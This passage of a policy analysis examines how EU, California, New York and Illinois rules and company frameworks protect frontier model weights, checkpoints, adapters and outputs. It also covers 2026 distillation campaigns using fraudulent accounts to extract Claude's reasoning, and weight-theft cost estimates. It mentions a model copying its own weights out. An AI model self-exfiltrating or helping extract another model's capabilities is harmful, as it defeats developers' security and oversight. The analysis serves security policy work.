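The result is different for Harrow, the hypothetical company that builds on open-weight models. If Harrow takes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, adds 3 × 10^25 (37.5 percent of the original) and sells access in Europe, it becomes a provider with security duties. It would not become one if it added only 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or 32.5 percent.

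If Harrow cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Both of Harrow's projects exceed that. The limit is therefore eight times higher if the original developer publishes its compute.

The Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers reported having seen institutions materially change an open model's capabilities with far less compute and fairly small data sets. Harrow could cheaply make an open model expert at hacking and have no duty to secure it, as under the AI Diffusion Rule. The threshold may be reasonable for deciding who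 has to write documentation, but as a security rule it leaves out most of what Harrow would make.

### "Unreleased model weights" in California

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law sets no minimum standard for those practices.

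A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Legislators raised the figure from $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Revenue is an odd test for a rule about unreleased models, because a research company funded by investors and selling nothing could train the largest model in the world without having to describe how it secures the weights.

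For companies that do qualify, three definitions determine what they must protect:

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, including later fine-tuning.
- A *model weight* is "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training".
- A *frontier developer* is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold.

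Because of the word "intends", the law covers a developer from the first day of a training run, when the model has used almost none of its planned compute. Read literally, however, the law does not count the model's weights as weights "in a frontier model" until the run passes 10^26 operations, so the framework does not have to cover them before then.

The definition of a developer provides a good argument against the literal reading. It refers to initiating the training of a frontier model, which nobody could do if a model became one only after 10^26 operations. The definition makes sense only if "frontier model" can include a model still in training, whose weights would then be model weights. A court would probably find this persuasive, since a rule about unreleased weights is plainly meant to apply before release.

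That argument is weaker if the run stops early. Suppose Northgate plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations but stops at 9 × 10^25 because the model is already good enough. Northgate intended to pass the threshold but never produced the frontier model it had planned.

"Unreleased" also needs interpreting, because SB 53 does not define it. The better reading is that weights remain unreleased when a model is offered through an API, because customers receive answers and not the weights. A company might argue that the weights stop being unreleased on launch day, since the law requires developers to publish a model's "release date" when they deploy it, and deployment includes offering it through an API. Under that reading, the company could leave the model's security out of its framework just as it began copying the model onto thousands of servers. Adopting the EU Code's wording about download and deletion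 would remove the doubt.

SB 53 is much weaker on reporting thefts than the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It requires a company to tell California about stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The committee listed this among the changes made to address opposition, in which legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The Code requires signatories to report a serious breach within five days, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers a model copying itself out.

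### A checkpoint at 90 percent

The gap below 10^26 operations would matter little if an unfinished model were much worse than a finished one. A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gives a rough idea of the difference. They fitted it to more than 400 training runs, and engineers call it the Chinchilla formula after a model in the same paper:

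loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The constant 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training removes. The middle term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the last term shrinks as the model trains on more data.

Northgate starts training a model with 500 billion parameters and plans to finish just above 10^26 operations. An intruder copies the checkpoint when training is 90 percent complete.

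1. The full run uses 10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^11), or about 33.3 trillion tokens. The checkpoint has seen 30 trillion.
2. The size term is 0.0428 in both cases, because the number of parameters does not change.
3. The data term is 0.0672 for the full run and 0.0692 for the checkpoint.
4. The predicted loss is 1.800 for the finished model and 1.802 for the checkpoint.

A model with a loss of 1.800 gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 16.53 percent, and a model with a loss of 1.802 gives it about 16.50 percent. This difference would be hard to notice in use.

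The same calculation works for earlier checkpoints. The last column uses the computing price assumed for SB 1047.

| Share of the run completed | Operations | Predicted loss | Cost for a thief to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10^25 | 1.861 | $125 million |
| 50 percent | 5 × 10^25 | 1.814 | $69 million |
| 90 percent | 9 × 10^25 | 1.802 | $14 million |
| 100 percent | 10^26 | 1.800 | None |

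These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest model used to fit the formula had 16 billion parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and got different constants. Their constants give an even smaller gap between the 90 percent checkpoint and the finished model, about 0.001.

A more serious problem is that the formula describes completed runs. It predicts the loss of a model whose developer planned from the start to stop at 30 trillion tokens. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run can be noticeably worse because the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is still high. Developers keep it high for much of the run, which makes the weights overshoot good values, and lower it toward the end so that the weights settle. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that losses measured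 partway through a long run overstate the loss that a run planned to stop at that point would reach.

A thief can repair much of this. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) found that training at a constant learning rate and then lowering it over a short final phase worked about as well as a standard schedule. Someone who stole the 90 percent checkpoint could run that final phase for $14 million or less and would have saved $125 million. They would need a suitable data set, though not necessarily Northgate's.

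Developers also tend to save their best data for the end of training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding small amounts of high-quality mathematics data at the end of pretraining improved its 8-billion-parameter model by 24 percent on a test of school mathematics, but made a negligible difference to its 405-billion-parameter model. The extra coding stage in *Priming Base Models*, however, brought clear gains. How far a late checkpoint falls short of the finished model therefore depends on the model, the task and what data the developer saved for the end.

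The checkpoint would also lack post-training, so it would continue text instead of answering questions as a finished assistant does. Post-training is comparatively cheap to add, as DeepSeek's spending on R1 showed.

This evidence suggests that a checkpoint taken 90 percent of the way through training has most of the finished model's value to a capable thief, while one taken at 10 percent has little. It does not suggest that the value jumps at 10^26 operations.

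### Variants, compressed copies and add-ons

Developers also hold files that do not look like a finished model. The European column below assumes the provider sells the main model in the EU and cannot use the exemption for inferior models.

| File | EU guidelines and Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights served only through an API | Protected | Protected on the better reading |
| Internal variant without safety training | Protected | Protected |
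| Compressed copy | Protected | Probably protected |
| Adapter stored in its own file | Probably protected | Unclear |
| Reward model made from the main model | Probably protected | Unclear |
| Reward model trained separately from a small model | Probably not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 covers internal variants well. Its compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a copy that Northgate fine-tunes for $1,000 inherits the original's count of more than 10^26 operations. The EU Code also provides for such variants by instructing signatories to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safety measures and to take account of the security risk.

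A compressed copy rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Northgate's 500-billion-parameter model fills 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight and 250 gigabytes at 4 bits, where it may work nearly as well. The rounded weights still seem to be parameters "adjusted through training", because training produced the values that were rounded, though a company could argue that rounding a number is not training.

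At the 127 kilobytes per second calculated earlier for a 2-terabyte model, the full copy of this smaller model would take 91 days to leak, and the compressed copy would take 23. A company that bases its network limits on the size of the full weights will therefore set them too high.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The developer trains two thin grids of numbers and adds their product to a large grid in the model, instead of retraining the large grid itself. A grid of 16,384 by 16,384 has 268 million numbers. A typical adapter for it, with thin grids 16 numbers wide, has about 524,000, or 0.2 percent as many. Adapters on that scale for the whole model would fill about 2 gigabytes and could leak through the same connection in under five hours.

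An adapter does nothing without its base model. But if a thief already has the base model, or if it is open-weight, the adapter may contain everything that made the developer's version special. Under SB 53, the adapter's parameters are clearly part of a frontier model while the two are running together. The status of a file that holds only the adapter is less clear, because that file is not itself a foundation model. The European approach works better here because it covers the provider's later development of the model, whatever form the files take. The Commission adds that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control over the weights may help determine who modified it. This matters because the developer may be storing the customer's adapter.

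Reward models score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers often build one by copying a language model and replacing its last layer, so that it produces a single score instead of text. SB 53 applies only to models "designed for generality of output", so it may not cover a model that only produces scores. Yet most of the copied weights may have changed little, and a competent thief could attach a new last layer and train the model to produce text again. Developers should therefore guard such a reward model like the original. A reward model built from a small, separate model would reveal something about the developer's methods but would not give a thief a frontier model.

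### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act copies the definitions in California's SB 53 but words the security duty slightly differently. The New York State Assembly's amending bill requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the security of unreleased weights, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" the subject. A vague description that meets California's requirement might therefore fail in New York. Both laws treat checkpoints the same way because they share a definition of a model weight.

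New York also comes closer than California to requiring a licence. From January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The statement must be renewed every two years and covers ownership, addresses and contacts, but not security. However, the new office that receives it can write rules and add reporting requirements, so it may be able to require companies to explain how they handle checkpoints.

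Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls its thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two states. The act's security item again refers to "unreleased model weights". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises the item as "cybersecurity protections for model weights", without "unreleased", which suggests that the firm didn't consider the word much of a limit.

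Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power. The definition omits the words "intends to use", which appear in California's, so it is less clear whether Illinois covers a company during its first large training run. An established company such as Northgate would be covered anyway because of the models it has already trained.

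From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, unlike the other two states, to hire an independent auditor every year. All three states let companies redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, so an outsider may learn little about how a company stores its weights. An Illinois auditor gets the unredacted version and any other materials it reasonably needs. But the auditor checks only whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which lets the company write its own framework. If that framework does not mention checkpoints, the auditor has little basis for objecting to how the company stores them.

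A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly was worded more broadly. It would have required developers to describe "cybersecurity practices relating to frontier models" as well as the security of unreleased weights. Practices "relating to" frontier models could easily include how a company stores the checkpoints it makes them from.

### What companies say they protect

Since the state laws leave so much to each company's framework, their real scope depends on what companies write. Twelve companies' safety policies share a section on model weight security, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the versions that five leading American developers had in place in November 2025:

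| Company | Policy | Main object of its security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Model weights |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Models that reach its "High" capability level |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Model weights, with protection matched to RAND's levels |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | The model, against hacking and theft |
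| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Critical information about its models |

xAI's phrase is the broadest, and could cover code or a training recipe if the company wanted it to. It is also the hardest to enforce, because xAI decides what is critical. "Model weights" naturally includes a checkpoint, but a company that left its checkpoints on a poorly protected cluster could say it had meant the finished ones.

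These policies also tie stronger security to capability thresholds. Companies test models to find out whether they have crossed a threshold, but training continues between tests, so a checkpoint could have dangerous abilities for a while before the company's policy required stronger protection. Companies can avoid this by applying the stronger measures whenever they expect a model to cross a threshold during training.

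Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, which it did on December 19, 2025. Anthropic describes the document as covering "how we protect model weights", again without the word "unreleased". This wording is broader than the statute's in one respect, because it clearly covers models already on sale.

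A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores cover risk management as a whole and only what companies have written down, so a company may guard its weights much better than its score suggests. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which would make it hard for a regulator to prove a violation.

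### The case for narrow wording

Narrow wording is clearer, since a company can count operations but can't measure how valuable a checkpoint would be to a thief. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes, to favour simpler tests and ones that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. Narrowness may also have helped the bill pass. The committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", and Anthropic supported it, although two trade groups remained opposed.

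Cost is another concern. At the ratio given earlier, a full checkpoint of a 500-billion-parameter model is about 6 terabytes. A developer that saved one every six hours for 90 days would have 360 checkpoints, or more than 2 petabytes. Researchers need to open some of these quickly to find out why a run has gone wrong. If opening each one required a security officer's approval, engineers would lose time on an expensive cluster.

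The strongest objection is that a rule treating every experiment as a frontier model would slow research, including safety research. Researchers test ideas on small models before trying them in a large run, and they constantly copy and break these models. Companies also argue, with some justification, that they already have strong commercial reasons to protect a checkpoint that cost $100 million.

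The EU guidelines address much of this without setting a compute threshold within the training run. The lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, so it excludes the small experiments that come before. Companies can delete checkpoints they no longer need, which ends the duty to protect them. They can keep the rest on the same protected cluster as the model in training, and the Code lets them match their security measures to the model's abilities. An engineer with permission to work on the run would not need new approval for each file.

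A company will pay to keep its model from rivals because it loses money if one of them gets it. But it does not bear most of the damage if a criminal or a hostile state uses the model to attack other people, so it will probably spend less on security than those people would want.

California could close the gap with a short amendment extending the definition of a model weight to any parameter in a model that a developer is training, or has trained, with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations. The law already applies this test to developers, and the amendment would also cover training runs that stop early. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but the law directs it to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Legislators may therefore have to identify the problem with the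 definition of a model weight themselves.

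## Copying a model through its outputs, 2026

Finished weights, checkpoints and adapters are files, so a thief has to get into the developer's systems to take them. But a rival can distil some of a model's abilities from answers it collects as a customer, without taking any files. In 2026 American developers and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, and members of Congress proposed to punish it as theft.

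### What the companies and agencies alleged

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China. It reported that three Chinese developers had nevertheless used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
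|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished responses. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Developers often hide some or all of a model's reasoning from customers, partly because it makes good training material.

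Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It found MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That suggests MiniMax wanted the newest abilities, although ordinary customers switch to new models too. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the account records, so outsiders largely have to trust the attribution.

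OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reported. It also complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to Computer Weekly. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

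In July a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the broadest accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The targets included reasoning, mathematics, software engineering, legal work and customer service.

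Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original R1. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

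China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. In response to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had not intentionally used text from OpenAI's models in the last stage of V3's pretraining, though some web pages they had collected contained it.

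### How much the copying helped

The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' model development, inferring this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. But scale shows only that the companies wanted the outputs, and a company may pay for a lot of data that improves its model only slightly.

*From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article published some months before the advisory, supported sanctions but acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. The debate had so far rested on disclosures by the American developers, who have something to gain. Anthropic, for example, used its findings to argue for the chip export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. China's government has an equally obvious reason to deny the allegations.

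DeepSeek greatly improved its own student models with roughly 800,000 examples, which gives some idea of what these volumes could do. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude are 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. On these figures, Claude could have helped MiniMax a great deal and probably helped DeepSeek much less. The comparison is rough, because one exchange may be a single step in a long coding task, and a small student has more to learn from a strong teacher than a model that is already nearly as good does.

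Sceptics stress how much a distiller has to do for itself. Hansen (2026) argues for sanctions in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, but links to a New York Times report saying that a Chinese company must already have built a fairly powerful system before it can use the outputs. The company also needs chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* says that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that distillation probably helped as well. Anthropic itself says that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips.

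The most likely explanation is that the accused companies did most of their own pretraining and used outputs from American models to save time and money on post-training. Nobody outside the companies can say how much they saved, because a proper test would require training the same model with and without those outputs, and only the companies have the data to do that.

A regulator deciding what to put in a licence needs to know only whether a model's outputs can cheaply transfer difficult skills to another model, and DeepSeek's student models had already shown that they can.

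### What the bills protect

The main bill is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, after an amendment that gave the Commerce Department most of the work originally assigned to the State Department, according to IAPS. In June Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which kept the bill's name and definitions. FDD Action (2026), a foreign policy advocacy group, campaigned for its passage. In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it.

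The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs

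A closed-source model is one whose owner is American, keeps the weights private, sets terms of use and offers access through an interface it controls.

H.R. 8283 in effect protects access to the service against people who break the rules in order to train a model. Because the definition refers to querying, it probably does not cover an intruder who copies the weights from a server, despite the bill's title. An introductory clause makes this less clear by listing weights and architectures among the things that extraction attacks acquire. The bill also does not protect outputs as such. Someone who finds Claude's answers on a public website and trains on them has not queried Claude. The bill does not mention hidden reasoning, but it would cover a company that used false accounts to reconstruct that reasoning for training.

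The bill would penalize only the copier. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and would then publish a list of them. A committee of agencies would vote on export restrictions against later attackers, and the president could freeze the American assets of identified attackers. Developers could choose to report attacks to the government. Northgate, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, could sell unlimited access to anyone with a credit card without violating the bill.

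A second bipartisan bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is closer to a security duty because it concerns how developers defend themselves. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides wanted the standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing among open models. Until then, it would be unclear whether the bill protected outputs, hidden reasoning or only access.

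Another proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, would give a legal defence to developers who cooperate in good faith against security risks, including theft and distillation. Competitors currently hesitate to share information about these risks because they fear antitrust claims. The bill would remove that excuse for inaction, but it would not require developers to act.

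### Capability that leaves through the product

A developer could fully comply with a duty to secure its weights and still lose much of what made them valuable. Suppose a rival collects 16 million answers from Northgate's large model, averaging 1,000 tokens each. That comes to 16 billion tokens, or about 64 gigabytes of text. The rival has collected all of it without accessing the weights, which never leave Northgate's servers.

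Limits on network traffic would not help much either. The limit of 127 kilobytes per second calculated earlier for weights would let those answers out in six days, and the connection is there to deliver answers. Northgate could meet nearly all of the measures in RAND's higher security levels and still lose the answers, because those measures restrict who can open the weights, and the copier needs only to be a customer.

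A licence could address this by requiring Northgate to protect its weights, to "prevent model extraction", or to control access to its models' outputs. The table applies each wording to four events, assuming that the first and third wordings require reasonable measures.

| Event | Protect weights | Prevent model extraction | Control access to outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights | Breach if security was poor | Unclear | No breach |
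| A rival uses false accounts to collect 16 million answers for training | No breach | Breach | Breach if Northgate's checks were poor |
| A customer openly trains a small in-house tool on 5,000 answers | No breach | Breach on a broad reading | No breach |
| A company trains on answers bought from Northgate's customers | No breach | Breach on a broad reading | Probably no breach |

The first wording is clear and enforceable but misses every case of distillation.

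The second is the worst of the three because it leaves unclear whether "extraction" means copying weights or learning from answers, and it requires a result that Northgate cannot guarantee. In the New York Times report that Hansen links to, Lino Le Van, a researcher at alphaXiv, says it is "basically impossible to stop distillation." Martindale notes that buying other people's conversations is a harder problem than direct attacks, since the developer never deals with the buyer. If Northgate could lose its licence whenever a distiller succeeded, it would be punished for having a popular product.

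Importing the definition from H.R. 8283 would make the wording more precise but would give Northgate an incentive to weaken its own protections. The bill excludes any training that complies with the owner's terms. That makes sense in a sanctions law, where the owner is the victim and wants strict terms. Under a licence, the owner is the company being regulated. The definition is no use as a security condition because Northgate could satisfy it by deleting the ban on training from its terms and no longer checking where customers live, which would turn most extraction attacks into permitted use.

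The third wording works better because it concerns Northgate's own conduct. A regulator could require Northgate to verify large customers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close offending accounts and report major campaigns. The three agencies recommend similar monitoring. The wording would also need to cover cloud companies, because many customers reach models through them. If those companies did no checks, Northgate's checks would be much less useful.

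If a competitor learns from a model's answers, the loss falls mostly on the developer, which already has a strong reason to prevent it. The argument for making prevention a duty under a security licence rests on the harm to other people if dangerous abilities end up in a model without safeguards. Anthropic says that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and the experiments on what student models inherit suggest at least that nobody should count on it. This argument supports tight controls on a model's most advanced hacking abilities, for example, but not a duty to stop a competitor from copying its writing style.

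Access should therefore be a separate condition with its own standard, rather than an item on the list of protected assets. Northgate has to reveal its product's answers to sell them, but it can keep secret the outputs it doesn't sell, such as hidden reasoning and large sets of model-written training examples, and those belong on the list. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would fill only about 17 gigabytes. An intruder who copied a similar collection from Northgate could train a student model on it without sending Northgate's model any questions.

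### Customers, researchers and ordinary distillation

Distillation is an ordinary part of AI development, and Anthropic and the three agencies all call the technique legitimate. It is hard to define illegitimate distillation without also covering legitimate uses.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but objects that it relies too heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts that change often, differ between companies and forbid many things that pose little security risk. Suppose a German start-up pays for access to a model under its own name and uses 5,000 of its answers to train a program that sorts customers' emails. If the developer's terms forbid training any other model, the bill treats this as a model extraction attack. The bill mostly concerns China and Russia, but it also counts any foreign company that carries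 out such an attack as an "entity of concern", so the start-up could end up on the same public list as DeepSeek.

Defenders of the bill can reply that a breach of terms counts only if those terms specifically forbid training, and that sanctions are optional. The government probably wouldn't freeze a start-up's assets over 5,000 answers, but the start-up would still be relying on officials' good sense. Maldonado would instead limit the offence to "intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract model capabilities". In practice this would require both deception and scale, whereas under the bill a breach of terms is enough. Maldonado's version would not cover a large rival that openly bought millions of answers, but the developer would know who the rival was and could close its account.

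Academic testing is a harder case. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published Maldonado's article, warns that a careless law could criminalise standard benchmarking. H.R. 8283 covers only querying meant to build or improve another model, so a researcher who trains no model has a good defence. But the bill lets officials infer that purpose from the volume and pattern of queries and from their concentration on particular abilities. A benchmark would show these signs because it consists of thousands of similar questions about one ability. A company that tests a competitor's model while developing its own, as most do, would show another of the bill's warning signs, which is querying that coincides with the development of a new model. Maldonado proposes an explicit exemption for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

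The Center for Data Innovation also fears that American developers could lose the use of distillation while foreign ones keep it. H.R. 8283 mostly avoids this because its penalties are aimed at foreign companies. An American company that distilled a competitor's model would face only a lawsuit from the competitor. Johnson points out that American developers are themselves defending lawsuits from writers, artists and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work without permission. This weakens the developers' complaint that distillation is unfair more than it weakens the security argument against it.

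Under a licence condition, Northgate would decide whom to cut off, and a company afraid of losing its licence would probably cut off too many people. Researchers who send large batches of strange questions would be among the first to lose access. A regulator could reduce this incentive by stating that Northgate does not breach its licence by serving a researcher or business whose identity and purpose it has reasonably checked.

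The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that leave legitimate customers' service intact, but any detection system will sometimes be wrong. If Northgate mistook a hospital for a distiller, the hospital would receive worse answers and might never find out. If Northgate closed the account instead, the hospital would know and could complain. The drawback is that a real distiller would also learn that it had been noticed. A licence should at least forbid secret changes to answers that a customer might rely on for something important.

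## Algorithmic insights, code and data recipes: the thefts and RAND's 2026 framework

A rival that distils a model can copy much of what the model can do, but learns little about how its developer built it. The developer's methods are in its code, documents and employees' memories. In six incidents between 2022 and October 2026, people stole such material, exposed it or allegedly tried to obtain it. None of the published accounts reports a theft of model weights.

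### What left the companies

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that executives told staff that April but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and had no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI lost design know-how but no weights or code, so a legal duty to report stolen weights would not have changed the executives' decision.

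The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, produced much more evidence because it went to trial. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another. The documents contained designs, mostly for hardware and the software that runs it, including Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

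A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In closing arguments, Ding's lawyers had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026).

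Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*. These measures punish the thief and his associates, whereas a licence condition would have addressed how one engineer could send 2,000 pages to a private account over the course of a year.

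In March 2026 attackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. One victim was Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach and that its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. About 4 terabytes were stolen, including 939 gigabytes of Mercor's source code, according to court filings and the hackers, as reported in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The breach may also have exposed how Mercor's customers choose data, label it and plan their training. If so, several AI companies lost parts of their data recipes at once through a supplier's systems, which a licence condition covering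 only a developer's own network would not have protected.

At about the same time, Anthropic accidentally released some of its source code, which the security company Halborn (2026) identifies as the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) records the release as a leak, not a hack.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later, originally over source code as well as other confidential information. A federal judge dismissed the OpenAI suit for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or knew that he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*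 (2026). She regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring and wrote that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. A security rule for know-how is also hard to write without restricting routine hiring, because engineers take their experience with them when they change jobs.

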